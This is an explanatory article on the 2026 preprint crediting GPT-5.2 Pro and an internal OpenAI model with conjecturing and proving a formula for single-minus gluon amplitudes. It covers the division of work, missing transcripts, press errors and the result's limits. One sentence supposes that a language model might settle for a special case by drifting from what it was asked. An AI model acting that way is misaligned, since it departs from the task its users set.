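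Two other accounts seem to contradict him, mostly because they mix up R1 with the half-collinear regime, the larger set of momenta for which the amplitude can be nonzero. Anthropic writes that the human physicists identified "the kinematic regime", meaning the half-collinear regime, which they did identify. Latent Space's introduction credits the model with finding the half-collinear regime, but a footnote describes this as one particle decaying into all the others, which is R1.

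The only remaining evidence is Lupsasca's account, and it is hard to know how much the physicists suggested in their prompts. Krys guesses that they gave only a general instruction to look for some special configuration. Something like this happened in the follow-up work on gravitons, for which OpenAI did publish a conversation. There, one of the physicists asked whether there was "any regime where we can further simplify" an expression, and offered a particular ordering of the variables as an example. Krys credits the AI with finding the special region in that case too, and it did find it, but after the physicist had suggested looking for one.

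This kind of permission can be a large part of the help. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), a blog post by 4gravitons, a physicist who has worked on amplitudes, points out that a student would rarely settle for a special case without an adviser's approval, because students don't know which partial results are worth publishing. A language model might settle for one for a worse reason, by drifting from what it was asked. A physicist would restrict the problem because a formula for one region often leads to formulas for the others. It is unclear from the published accounts whether GPT-5.2 Pro had such a reason.

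GPT-5.2 Pro most likely proposed R1 after the physicists asked it for a simplification. Only the transcript could show whether they also asked it for a special region.

### The internal model's 12 hours

For the proof, the group used the internal model, which Strominger nicknamed "Super Chat". According to Lupsasca, they started a new session, stated the problem "in a very sharp way" and asked for the general amplitude in region R1. They told the model about the region because they now knew it was "the special place to look". They did not give it Equation 39, but after 12 hours it returned the same formula, with a proof.

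In *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs*, an episode of a data science podcast, Krohn says the physicists gave the internal model the formula and asked it only for the proof. This is probably a simplification, since Lupsasca, who was there, and OpenAI both say the model came up with the formula.

It is less clear whether the internal model had the small cases. 4gravitons, working from what was public in March, understood that the internal model started from the same long expressions as GPT-5.2 Pro. In the interview, one of the hosts said the model had worked "without the limiting cases", and Lupsasca agreed. They had just been discussing the simplified expressions, so he may have meant only that the model did not have those. No one has said whether the prompt contained the recursion from which the proof starts. If it did, the model had much less to derive than if it had to begin with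 Feynman diagrams.

Lupsasca says they withheld the formula to get "an extra confirmation" from a different model. This makes a lucky guess less likely, but the two runs were not fully independent. The second began with the region the first had found, and the two models may be closely related. OpenAI's post describes the internal model as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, but Guevara and colleagues call it "a new internal OpenAI model". Lupsasca says that it was "extra strong at physics" and that developing such abilities is part of his job, which sounds like it had extra training as well as extra software. Krys wonders whether it was several copies working in parallel, with another model choosing the best approach.

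Other researchers might have been able to build something similar if the internal model was GPT-5.2 with better software around it, but they could not have if OpenAI had trained it further for physics.

Lupsasca says the proof in the preprint is "basically what the AI came up with". The preprint gives a sketch of the proof in the authors' own presentation, and they have not released the model's original text, so it is hard to tell where the central idea came from. The proof borrows from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old calculation method that tracks the order of events. 4gravitons notes that none of the authors is known for using it regularly, though Matthew Schwartz, a colleague of Strominger's at Harvard, has recently used it in a different area of amplitudes research. Latent Space's introduction goes further, describing the technique as unknown to the authors.

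The preprint's first appendix makes that doubtful. It uses the same method to derive an identity behind the recursion, and the physicists had a version of the recursion before the models became involved. No one has said who wrote the appendix. If the physicists derived the identity themselves, they already knew the method, and the internal model may have picked it up from their work. If a model derived it, the models contributed more than the preprint or OpenAI's post credits them with.

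### Checking and writing

The physicists then took about a week to go through the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper, which they posted on 12 February. No account mentions a model helping with these checks. The physicists were responsible for judging the proof correct, and anyone can now repeat their checks, so doubts about the prompts aren't reasons to doubt the formula.

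It is not known how much of the gluon paper's text a model drafted, and Lupsasca gives no breakdown of who wrote what. For the graviton paper, he says that much of the final text comes from a draft by GPT-5.2 Pro, but that Strominger wrote the abstract and introduction because the model's introduction was more generic and did not connect the result to the rest of physics.

4gravitons compares the models to the student in an ordinary student project. Senior researchers notice something odd and do some messy calculations, then an eager student turns them into a clean general result. Guevara once had much the same role, as a master's student whom 4gravitons helped to mentor.

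### The missing transcripts

OpenAI has published no prompts or model output for the gluon work. Lupsasca added some details in a thread on X, but according to the blog 4gravitons, the thread, the preprint and the announcement together still gave no real way to judge how much came from people and how much from the models. The blog post ends with a list of open questions, including what the internal model's prompt contained, whether the model succeeded on its first try without feedback, and what the run cost. Lupsasca partly answered the first question in an interview, saying that the prompt named the region, but the others remain open.

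Lupsasca has defended the preprint's brief account of the AI. He says the authors wanted a physics paper that stood on its own, and he compares a longer account to a description in an old paper of how its authors swapped floppy disks. He admits they could have communicated the story better. 4gravitons doesn't suspect them of hiding anything, because theoretical physics papers rarely record who did what. But the blogger considers the usual practice "entirely inappropriate" for a paper that showcases a new technology.

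Lupsasca's defence works for the preprint, where the formula is what matters, but less well for OpenAI's announcement, whose headline is about what GPT-5.2 did. The conversations are the evidence for that claim, and a company can publish them alongside a paper without including them in it. OpenAI did this three weeks later for its graviton work, in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026).

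That transcript runs to about 110 pages but leaves out the summaries of the model's reasoning, and the group did not share a separate chat about the symmetries of the amplitudes. OpenAI praises GPT-5.2 Pro for using "a beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, which turns certain sums over branching diagrams into a single determinant. Lupsasca says that Guevara and Skinner had not thought of it. Yet the human prompts that Krys lists include an instruction to "use the matrix tree thm" to simplify an expression. This doesn't refute Lupsasca, since the model may have brought up the theorem in an earlier answer. Outsiders can check this in the transcript, but they cannot do the same for region R1.

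Krys lists eleven follow-up prompts. The first four are brief nudges such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that". The other seven are mostly longer and more specific, with requests for particular simplifications or instructions on the draft's notation, structure and content. Krys still sees no strong steering in the conversation, and suspects that the gluon work needed little human input too. The evidence for that is thin, because the later prompts guide the work and the model had the finished gluon paper to copy from.

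A prompt can also guide a model toward a solution. In the same month, OpenAI also tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. Anthropic pointed out that the prompt for one problem named the type of argument to use and warned the model where the difficulty lay. There is no evidence that the gluon prompt was like this, but "a very sharp way" of stating a problem could include such hints.

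Repeating the experiment now would not establish which steps people did and which the models did. GPT-5.2 Pro was a public model, but the answer is on the internet, and outsiders never had access to the internal model.

### The steps in order

| Step | Who did it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Strominger, Skinner and Guevara | How they worded it for the models |
| Small cases (three to six gluons) | Guevara, by hand | Who derived the identity in the preprint's first appendix |
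| Choosing region R1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Lupsasca | Whether a prompt told it to look for a special region |
| Simplification | GPT-5.2 Pro, apparently with the help of Python code | How many attempts failed |
| Conjecture for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro, at the physicists' request; the internal model later found the same formula | Whether the internal model had the small cases |
| Proof | The internal model, in about 12 hours | The prompt, the number of attempts and how much the authors rewrote |
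| Verification | The authors, by hand | Whether they also used models for some of the checks |
| Interpretation | Probably the authors | Who wrote which parts of the text |

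## How did the AAAS meeting, Science and the press report the result?

Much of the coverage took its facts, quotations and sometimes whole sentences from OpenAI's announcement. Several outlets made stronger claims than OpenAI had. Some of their errors came from loose wording in the announcement, but others, such as the statement that the work had passed peer review, contradict it.

### The AAAS meeting and *Science*

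OpenAI announced the result on the second day of the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), held in Phoenix from 12 to 14 February 2026. The association has more than 120,000 members and publishes the journal *Science*. According to 404 Media's *At the World’s Largest General Science Meeting, Surviving Trump Is the Topic*, the main theme was the damage the Trump administration had done to American science, such as terminating or freezing 7,800 research grants. The article covers talks on state politics, misinformation, coral reefs, ape gestures and asteroids, but not the gluon result. It mentions AI only once, when a primatologist describes using it to sort camera-trap videos. One reporter sees only a fraction of such a meeting, so the article is weak evidence of how the scientists there reacted to OpenAI's news.

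*Science* covered the result in a news article and, on 30 March, in a video. The journal publishes both research papers and journalism, but outside specialists review only the research papers before the editors accept them. The news coverage shows that the editors thought the result worth reporting, but it doesn't mean referees checked the formula.

The paper appeared on arXiv, a preprint server. At the Phoenix meeting, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurdsson, told 404 Media that the server delivers a thousand new papers every day and that its purpose is to get "the research circulating early because things happen fast". Very few of those papers make the news, but this one came with a company announcement and praise from well-known physicists.

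The summary of the *Science* video presents gravitons as the next step, although OpenAI had announced the graviton preprint on 4 March. The confusion may come from the February announcement, in which OpenAI first lists graviton amplitudes among the extensions for "subsequent investigations" but writes a few paragraphs later that GPT-5.2 has already helped with that extension.

### Whose words the press used

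*ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Craig's statement from the company's post. The Quantum Insider, a trade publication, reprints the statements by Craig and Arkani-Hamed from the same post. The Harvard Gazette, which belongs to Strominger's university, quotes only Strominger and Lupsasca. Every physicist quoted in these three articles had either co-written the preprint or already been quoted by OpenAI, so their agreement that the result matters is not independent confirmation.

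Two of the articles also misattribute statements. NDTV quotes OpenAI's sentence about checking the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion but attributes it to the preprint. The Quantum Insider reports that "the researchers" write in OpenAI's post that the work may serve as a template for AI-assisted research, but the word "template" came from Craig, who was not one of the researchers. NDTV's error does little harm to the facts, since Lupsasca wrote the post and co-wrote the preprint, but it makes a company's description of its own product look like part of a scientific paper.

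### Was the textbook wrong?

Accounts differ in how firmly they say physicists had ruled out the interaction. Smaller websites tended to say so most firmly, including Dear Hueman, Future Humanism and the blog gu-log, in its post *GPT-5.2 Spent 12 Hours Thinking and Derived a New Physics Formula* (2026).

| Source | How it describes the old view |
|---|---|
| Harvard Gazette | physicists "sometimes presumed" that such an amplitude could not exist |
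| The preprint | "often presumed to vanish" |
| OpenAI | an interaction "many physicists expected would not occur" |
| The Quantum Insider | "long thought impossible at the simplest level of calculation" |
| NDTV | "previously deemed impossible" |
| Krohn | "textbooks had declared impossible" |
| Dear Hueman | "The textbooks were too hasty" |
| gu-log | "Something Physicists Missed for 40 Years" |

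OpenAI calls the textbook conclusion "too strong" and explains that it holds only when the momenta have no special alignment. Dear Hueman's "too hasty" is a fair paraphrase, at least for books that leave out this condition.

Future Humanism goes further, writing that the story of "how that error got caught" starts "inside a language model's extended reasoning chain". This misdescribes a missing condition as a false result and credits a machine with finding it. Strominger, Skinner and Guevara had recognised the gap in the argument months before GPT-5.2 existed. Neither OpenAI nor the preprint contradicts this, so the website's error seems to be its own.

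The forty years in gu-log's title are also misleading. About that much time had passed since Parke and Taylor's formula, but physicists had not overlooked these amplitudes that whole time. Witten and Arkani-Hamed had both come across them before the group did, though nobody had the short formula.

### Did the model work alone for 12 hours?

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the formula, and an internal model then spent about 12 hours "coming up with the same formula" and proving it. In the body of NDTV's article, the internal model spent 12 hours generating "the formula and a formal proof". Leaving out "same" removes the indication that another model had found the formula first. A summary on the page, labelled as AI-written, attributes the formula and proof to 12 hours of "GPT-5.2 reasoning" and doesn't mention the internal model. In the headline, ChatGPT spent 12 hours deriving a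 formula.

The headline is partly right, because the internal model did find the formula again during its run. It misleads mainly by leaving out the earlier work by the physicists and GPT-5.2 Pro. NDTV's article mentions the calculations by hand, but the headline and automated summary do not.

OpenAI contributed to this confusion by using the name "GPT-5.2" for the whole achievement in its headline. The Harvard Gazette added to it by writing that the internal model solved the problem "in its entirety" and only afterwards explaining that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed the answer. A short notice about the article from Harvard's Society of Fellows mentions only one AI system, which it says solved the problem "after 12 hours of processing". The notice also attributes the claim of a first significant discovery to "the group", although only Lupsasca makes that claim in the full article.

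Another claim was that the model had worked independently. ScatterAI's *GPT-5.2 Derives a Verified Novel Formula in Theoretical Physics* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 as "independently proposing" the formula. OpenAI's post does not use the word, and its description contradicts it, because GPT-5.2 Pro started from expressions that people had calculated. Krohn uses a similar word, "autonomous", only for the internal model's 12-hour run. That is easier to defend because nobody has reported that the physicists stepped in during the run, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the transcript.

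Lupsasca's part in this is harder to judge because the descriptions linked to him vary. On 17 February he gave a special colloquium at Harvard. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI* (Harvard FAS, 2026), the university's notice for the talk, advertises a new result obtained "with the help of an internal OpenAI model" and calls language models "useful partners". The same month, he told the Harvard Gazette that the discovery was "done by an AI". The notice's wording fits the record better, though the quotation would probably make a more appealing headline.

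The Quantum Insider made the opposite mistake and gave the people too much credit. It writes several times, including in its opening summary, that human researchers proved the formula. According to the preprint, the internal model produced the proof. The Quantum Insider reports this correctly elsewhere in the same article, adding that the researchers then verified the proof.

The 12 hours also led to speculation about cost. A commentator on gu-log called Clawd guesses that the run "probably cost a few hundred dollars in API fees", the charges for using a model through its programming interface. Customers could not buy access to the internal model, so it had no such price. Clawd adds that the output might be worth "a Nobel-Prize-level insight", whereas Strominger said the findings would interest specialists in a subfield. The post does explain the checks well, comparing the Berends–Giele recursion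 to inspecting a house brick by brick from the foundation up.

### Was the paper peer-reviewed?

On 14 March, a month after the announcement, ScatterAI called the result "a peer-reviewed physics discovery with GPT-5.2 listed as a contributing agent", although the first sentence of the same item correctly describes the paper as a preprint. The mistake about peer review seems to be ScatterAI's own, since OpenAI had written only that the paper was "being submitted for publication". The Harvard Gazette also calls it a preprint, and The Quantum Insider ends with a note that papers on arXiv have not been through peer review.

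It may have come from the word "verified". OpenAI wrote in its subtitle that the authors had verified the formula, and ScatterAI put "verified" in its title. But authors checking their own work is not peer review. The distinction matters less for the formula than for most results, because any specialist can repeat the calculation. It matters more for the claim that this was an important discovery, because referees also judge whether a result is new and how much it adds to the field. In March, ScatterAI's readers had no reason to think that referees had done so.

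The second half of ScatterAI's sentence is also wrong, because the preprint credits the models in its text but does not list them as authors or contributors. The Harvard Gazette could leave readers with a similar impression, since it asked in its headline whether a chatbot can be a co-author and described ChatGPT as "a powerful fifth collaborator". The article later says that Weil joined the four physicists as the fifth author.

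### Does it happen inside protons and neutrons?

NDTV describes gluons as the carriers of the force that binds quarks inside protons and neutrons, and adds that without this force "atomic nuclei and the universe as we know it could not exist". The Harvard Gazette explains that the strong force holds the atomic nucleus together. These statements are true of gluons in general, but neither article mentions Klein space or complex momenta, so a reader could easily conclude that physicists had found a new process inside ordinary matter.

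Gluons inside real protons and neutrons cannot meet the formula's conditions. Dear Hueman mentions the half-collinear regime but concludes without qualification, "The interaction exists." It exists in the mathematics of Klein space, but no one could look for it in a particle collider.

OpenAI bears more responsibility for this misunderstanding than for the others. NDTV's opening sentence repeats the phrase "under specific conditions" from OpenAI's post, which never mentions that the conditions include a different kind of spacetime. The journalists who added the background about protons explained gluons correctly, but OpenAI had not told them why that background did not apply.

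Even the most careful news article, The Quantum Insider's, did not fully correct this. Its section on limits mentions complex momenta, which NDTV and the Harvard Gazette leave out. But it describes the half-collinear alignment as "not generic in ordinary Minkowski spacetime", meaning physical spacetime. This is close to OpenAI's phrase, "not typical", and both suggest that the alignment is rare but possible, when it is impossible for real momenta in ordinary spacetime.

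## How much do the preprint's restrictions limit its importance?

Because of the restrictions, the new formula changes no experimental predictions. Its importance depends on its value to theorists, especially those who study self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the gluon theory. By August 2026 at least three papers had built on the preprint, but two of them shared at least one author with it. The follow-up work by other people relied more on the physicists' finding that the amplitudes are nonzero than on Equation 39, which GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured.

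### No prediction changes

Collider experiments measure cross sections, which describe how often a process happens. Theorists predict them by squaring the amplitude and summing the results over a range of momenta. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, write that the new amplitudes "do not themselves contribute to cross sections". Even in Klein space, the momenta for which the amplitudes are nonzero form a slice with no volume.

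The old theorem also still holds. The amplitudes are still zero when the momenta have no special alignment, so nobody has to redo calculations that relied on this. The preprint's title, which says the amplitudes "are nonzero", leaves out the condition on the momenta, as many statements of the old rule did.

Louapre's *Did GPT 5.2 make a breakthrough discovery in theoretical physics?* appeared on the blog of the AI company Hugging Face. Plushcap's summary of the post attributes the old assumption to "a long-standing oversight", which is fair if the phrase refers to the missing condition. The summary also mentions the "non-standard" Klein spacetime.

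### Klein space and complex momenta

Working outside ordinary spacetime is normal in this field. Twistor theorists use Klein space because one of their main operations becomes a simple Fourier transform there. Researchers also often use it in celestial holography, which tries to describe particle collisions with a theory on the distant boundary of spacetime. Strominger and Skinner receive funding from a research collaboration on celestial holography. The preprint also notes that half-collinear momenta lie on a circle at the boundary of Klein space.

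The setting is legitimate, but that alone doesn't make the result important. Most physicists find calculations in Klein space or with complex momenta useful because they can carry the answers back to ordinary spacetime. The Parke–Taylor fraction keeps its form when carried back, but a single-minus amplitude vanishes because it consists only of spikes on a slice that ordinary spacetime does not contain.

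Brandhuber and colleagues offer the three-gluon amplitudes as a precedent, since the standard recursion (called BCFW, after Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten) starts from them. The same paper explains a weakness in this comparison. The recursion shifts the momenta by a complex variable and uses the isolated values at which an internal line's p² becomes zero. In the half-collinear regime, p² is zero for every value of the variable, so there are no isolated values to use and the recursion can't produce the new amplitudes. It also doesn't need them to build other amplitudes.

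Their argument from symmetry is better. Theorists care about which symmetries the full set of amplitudes obeys, and a claim about them is incomplete if it leaves out the spikes. The usual proof of the supersymmetric theory's hidden symmetry relies on the BCFW recursion and therefore doesn't cover the spikes, so Brandhuber and colleagues had to test the single-minus amplitudes separately. A violation would have been an exception to a symmetry that physicists regarded as exact at tree level.

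They also tried an integral over a geometric space called a Grassmannian. This integral gives the other tree amplitudes of that theory, but for the single-minus amplitudes it gave every factor except the stripped amplitude, which Equation 39 describes. They suspect that the integral needs more careful treatment for real momenta. This gives specialists a concrete problem, although solving it would not directly affect a cross section.

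Guevara and colleagues write only, in a footnote, that they "believe" the amplitudes exist for complex momenta. According to Brandhuber and colleagues, if one evaluates the amplitudes with delta functions suited to complex variables, every sign in the recursion becomes fixed, and the stripped amplitude has a single value (+1, −1 or 0) throughout the half-collinear regime. Equation 39 would then have little content, because it describes the pattern of jumps between those values.

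The result also depends on the iε in each internal line. The preprint uses Feynman's standard rule for this term and notes that other physicists have considered different rules in Klein space. In the identity for two diagrams, the spike comes entirely from the iε. If the principal value is used instead, which treats both sides of the singularity symmetrically, the two terms cancel and no spike remains. In ordinary spacetime, Feynman's rule has a physical justification because it keeps track of the order of events in time. Klein space has two times, so that justification does not carry over directly. The claim that the amplitudes are nonzero therefore rests partly on the assumption that Feynman's rule is the right one to use in Klein space.

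### Tree level and region R1

In ordinary spacetime, single-minus amplitudes come entirely from loops, and the new tree amplitudes don't correct the known loop results. Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the spikes leave some trace in the known one-loop amplitudes, which would connect them to ordinary spacetime, but they don't have an answer. If such a trace exists, it would help explain amplitudes that physicists have already calculated by other means.

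The restriction to region R1, where a line through the origin separates one gluon's arrow from all the others, becomes more severe as the number of gluons grows. With many arrows in random directions, almost any such line has about half of them on each side, so few configurations isolate one gluon. The Parke–Taylor formula, by contrast, holds for any number of gluons in any generic configuration.

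Outside R1 and its counterparts for the other gluons, physicists still need the recursion. Guevara and colleagues say they have a longer general formula and will publish it elsewhere. They also think a better choice of variables might lead to a simpler expression, perhaps even outside R1. If so, this restriction may be temporary, unlike the restriction to momenta that no experiment can produce.

### What physicists already knew

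Some of the result was more than twenty years old. In 2003 Witten found that gluon tree amplitudes in twistor space are concentrated on curves whose degree is one less than the number of minus gluons. With two minus gluons, as in the Parke–Taylor formula, the curve is a straight line. With one, the degree is zero and the curve shrinks to a point. In terms of momenta, this means that ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair of gluons, which is the half-collinear regime. Radu Roiban, Mark Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich continued this line of work in 2004.

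Anyone who followed this reasoning could have known where to look for a nonzero single-minus amplitude. But knowing where to look does not give the amplitude's value, or show that it is nonzero for four or more gluons. The preprint supplies a recursion for the value and a short formula in R1. The authors also acknowledge the earlier work. They write in the abstract that the amplitudes "are reconsidered", cite both earlier papers in a footnote, and thank Spradlin and Volovich for discussions.

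The earlier work therefore weakens the claim that physicists had overlooked these amplitudes, but it does not make Equation 39 any less new. Nobody did the calculation for two decades, probably in part because most people in the field wanted amplitudes they could use in ordinary spacetime, where the single-minus ones were no use.

### The puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory

The preprint's main argument for its wider importance concerns self-dual Yang–Mills theory, where Yang–Mills theory is the theory of gluons. Like an electromagnetic field, a gluon field has electric and magnetic parts, and an operation called duality exchanges them. Duality leaves a self-dual field unchanged. Such a field has to be complex-valued in ordinary spacetime but can be real-valued in Klein space, so Klein space is a natural setting for this theory.

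Waves in a self-dual field have only plus helicity. To describe how they interact, physicists add a second field for minus gluons. The theory then has only one kind of junction, with two plus ends and one minus end, and each internal line joins a plus end to a minus end. A tree with v junctions has v − 1 internal lines, which use up all but one of the v minus ends. Every tree diagram therefore has exactly one external minus gluon, so the single-minus amplitudes are the theory's only tree-level scattering amplitudes.

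If those amplitudes were zero for four or more gluons, the theory would have almost no scattering at tree level. Yet tree diagrams are supposed to contain the same information as the classical theory, for which mathematicians and physicists have known large families of exact solutions since the 1970s. Guevara and colleagues ask how nearly trivial amplitudes could reproduce such complicated solutions, and suggest that the new amplitudes "potentially" resolve this discrepancy.

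The word "potentially" is appropriate, since the preprint does not rebuild any classical solution from the amplitudes. There may also be another way out of the puzzle. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, a long pedagogical review, explains how classical solutions and tree amplitudes are related. One starts with several small plane waves and lets them interact according to the classical equation. Let J be the part of the solution that involves each wave exactly once, and k its total momentum. Up to a constant, the amplitude is

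$$\lim_{k^2\to 0}\;k^2\,J(k)$$

The limit is nonzero only if J becomes infinite as k² approaches zero. For generic momenta in the self-dual theory, J is essentially a Parke–Taylor fraction without its last bracket:

$$J\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\cdots\langle m{-}1,\,m\rangle}$$

Here m is the number of waves. This expression is nonzero but stays finite as k² approaches zero, so the amplitude vanishes. The waves can therefore interact in a complicated way even though the amplitude, which captures only what happens at k² = 0, is zero. The preprint itself gives the formula for J in its second appendix. This makes the puzzle less pressing, but whether the amplitudes alone contain enough information to recover the classical solutions is still an interesting question, and the spikes may provide the missing information.

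The restriction to tree level matters much less in this theory than in the full gluon theory, because this theory's quantum corrections stop after one loop and physicists already know its one-loop amplitudes. A complete account of the tree amplitudes would therefore fill the main remaining gap in what is known about its scattering. William Bardeen conjectured that the one-loop amplitudes come from an anomaly, a symmetry of the classical theory that fails in the quantum one. Brandhuber and colleagues would like to know how the new tree amplitudes relate to that conjecture.

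### From gluons to gravitons

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, published by the same five authors in March 2026, extends the method to gravity. It uses the same half-collinear regime and the same gap in the old argument. The puzzle about classical solutions also arises in gravity. Roger Penrose used twistor theory to solve classical self-dual gravity about fifty years ago and found many different solutions, yet physicists sometimes said that the theory's tree amplitudes vanish for more than three gravitons. The paper shows that these amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons.

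Gluon amplitudes depend on the order of the gluons' colours, but gravitons have no colour, so the graviton amplitude is the same in any order. The signs of brackets in the gluon formulas become absolute values. For four gravitons the stripped amplitude, here called M, is

$$M_{1234}=\tfrac12\Big(|[12]|\,|[34]|+|[13]|\,|[24]|+|[14]|\,|[23]|\Big)$$

With five gravitons the general expression already has 44 terms. As in the gluon work, the authors found a short formula by restricting the momenta. Graviton n, which has minus helicity, comes in and all the others go out. In addition, exactly one outgoing graviton, number n − 1, must have a larger z than the incoming one, where z again describes a particle's direction. Under these conditions the amplitude is a product:

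$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{a=1}^{n-2}\;\frac12\sum_{j\neq a}|[aj]|$$

For example, suppose three outgoing gravitons each have weight 1, and their z values are 0, 1 and 3. Graviton 4 then has weight −3 and z = 4/3. The general expression gives ½(5 + 3 + 8) = 8. The product's two factors are ½(1 + 3 + 4) = 4 and ½(1 + 2 + 1) = 2, so it also gives 8.

This region is narrower than R1. A configuration with four outgoing gravitons, two of them with a larger z than the incoming one, would satisfy the conditions for R1 but lies outside the region where the graviton paper proves its short formula. The paper leaves any simplification of the general solution to later work.

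The paper adds something that the gluon preprint lacks. Penrose's solutions come from an infinite-dimensional group of symmetries, known as $\mathcal{L}w_{1+\infty}$. The authors use the same symmetries to build the amplitudes, starting from three gravitons and adding one more at each step:

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\frac12\sum_{i\neq s}|[si]|\;M^{(i)}$$

Here s is the added graviton, and M with the label (i) is the amplitude without s, after adding the λ̃ of s to that of graviton i. For the four gravitons above, the three terms are again 5, 3 and 8. The same symmetries generate both the classical solutions and the amplitudes, which makes the proposed answer to the puzzle more convincing. The derivation assumes that the symmetry relation applies to single-minus amplitudes and that they vary smoothly within the region. The short formula doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it also follows from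 a recursion equivalent to Feynman diagrams. But the authors don't know whether the symmetries determine the amplitudes outside the region.

The paper describes AI's role in one sentence, which says that GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal model "played a significant role at all stages of this project". This credit is broader than the one in the gluon preprint but less specific, since it doesn't say which formulas or arguments came from which model. The published transcript shows some of what GPT-5.2 Pro contributed, including the use of the directed matrix-tree theorem.

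OpenAI was more cautious than in its February headline, writing that researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro "to help find" the result. It was less careful about the physics, saying the result concerned how particles can interact "in quantum gravity". This isn't wrong, since gravitons are quantum particles, but tree amplitudes are mostly the classical theory in another form, and the difficult problems of quantum gravity begin with loops.

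The graviton paper is good evidence that the method works beyond gluons. It is weaker evidence that the gluon result is important, because the same people wrote both papers and had already said in the gluon preprint that the construction "generalizes directly" to gravitons.

### Who has used the result?

| Work | Connection to the preprint's authors | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, March 2026 | The same five authors | Extends the method to gravity |
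| Brandhuber and colleagues, March 2026 | None of the preprint's authors took part | Extends the amplitudes to supersymmetric theories |
| Self-dual theory in curved spacetime, August 2026 | Strominger is a co-author | Recovers the three- and four-gluon amplitudes |
| Miller, August 2026 | Miller has written a paper with Guevara | Mentions the result in a footnote |

Brandhuber and colleagues, all at Queen Mary University of London, provide the best evidence of outside interest. Within two months, they produced the supersymmetric version promised in the preprint. They also wrote down a version for supergravity, the supersymmetric theory of gravity. The change from signs to absolute values reminded them of the "double copy", a method of building gravity amplitudes from two sets of gluon amplitudes, but they could not identify the two sets.

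The physicists note in their paper that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped with most of the calculations and that they confirmed all of them. This matters when judging a result by the papers that follow it. If an AI can do much of the calculation, a follow-up takes less time, so it is weaker evidence that the physicists thought the subject was important, though their choice of problem is still some evidence.

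In the third paper, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues (2026) study the self-dual theory in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a boundary. They hope that someone will find a theory on that boundary equivalent to the one inside. The flat-space amplitudes give them a target that their calculations should reproduce when the curvature disappears. This is a real use of the gluon result, but not an independent one. Strominger lists OpenAI as one of his affiliations on this paper, which he did not do on the February preprint, and Heuveline has published with Skinner.

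Heuveline and colleagues' paper and Miller's review came out in the same month and describe the same theory in opposite ways. Heuveline and colleagues write that at tree level "only the single-minus amplitudes are non-vanishing". Miller's abstract says that the only non-trivial amplitudes are one-loop amplitudes in which every gluon or graviton has plus helicity. Miller's chart of amplitudes gives zero for single-minus trees with more than three particles, and the review presents the proof that they vanish. A footnote adds that they are "not identically zero" in Klein space and cites the gluon preprint, the graviton paper, and Brandhuber and colleagues.

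Miller does not dispute the result, and the two descriptions are compatible if one counts only generic momenta. But the review covers the theories for which the new amplitudes should matter most, and Miller, who knows the subject and works with Guevara, treats them as an exception for a footnote. This suggests that they had not yet changed how specialists think about the theory. Miller also writes that one has to go beyond the classical level to find non-trivial scattering that a boundary theory could reproduce. The new amplitudes might change that by giving such a theory something to reproduce at tree level, but the review does not pursue the idea.

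Equation 39 has had less influence than the result as a whole, and outsiders have so far mainly used the part of the work that people did. Brandhuber and colleagues needed a proof for all half-collinear momenta, so they worked with the signs and step functions of the general recursion instead of the short formula for R1. Heuveline and colleagues checked only the three- and four-gluon cases, which the physicists had calculated by hand. The graviton paper makes the most use of the models' contribution, because it restricts the momenta in a similar way and follows the same three steps of proof.

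Anthropic wrote in February that the open question was how far the method generalises. The method has since been extended to gravity and supersymmetric theories with little change to the basic idea. It has not been extended to generic momenta, and at tree level it cannot be, because the old theorem still holds there.

### Has a journal published it?

OpenAI said in February that the gluon paper was on its way to a journal, but it seems that none had published it by August. Miller's bibliography of 229 works lists both the gluon and graviton papers only as preprints, although it gives journal references for other papers from 2026. The bibliography may be out of date, so this isn't conclusive.

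Six months without publication would not be unusual, and theorists in this field routinely use preprints before referees approve them. A referee could help most by judging how much the paper adds to the work of Witten and of Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich.

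## Did GPT-5.2 create something new or search for a pattern?

GPT-5.2 Pro probably found Equation 39 largely by searching for a pattern, but the formula was new because nobody had written it down before. Both descriptions can be true, since a search can produce something new. The case for something more inventive rests on the choice of region R1 and on the internal model's proof. The question itself doesn't support that case, because the physicists had chosen it before GPT-5.2 existed.

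### What the physicists said

Craig came closest to calling the work creative. He wrote in OpenAI's announcement that "dialogue between physicists and LLMs [large language models] can generate fundamentally new knowledge". He credited the dialogue, and elsewhere in his statement he described physicists "working hand-in-hand with AI". He did not discuss how GPT-5.2 Pro reached the formula, so his statement would be just as true if the model had tried thousands of candidates and kept the one that worked.

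A YouTube video that Krys criticises uses the same quotation to argue that people made the discovery and the AI only automated the laborious part. Krys replies that the model also identified region R1, which the video leaves out, and that scientists have always made progress through dialogue, for example between a doctoral student and an adviser. The second reply shows that a participant in a dialogue can have ideas of their own, but not that the model had any.

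Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that working with the model felt for a moment like working with "a creative person", and "not just a machine that was crunching through stuff". He had not been easy to impress, since ChatGPT had earlier given him clever-sounding answers that did not hold up when he examined them. But he also called the feeling "all psychological", and he did not say which answer caused it. A program that tries thousands of possibilities and shows only the successful one could produce the same feeling.

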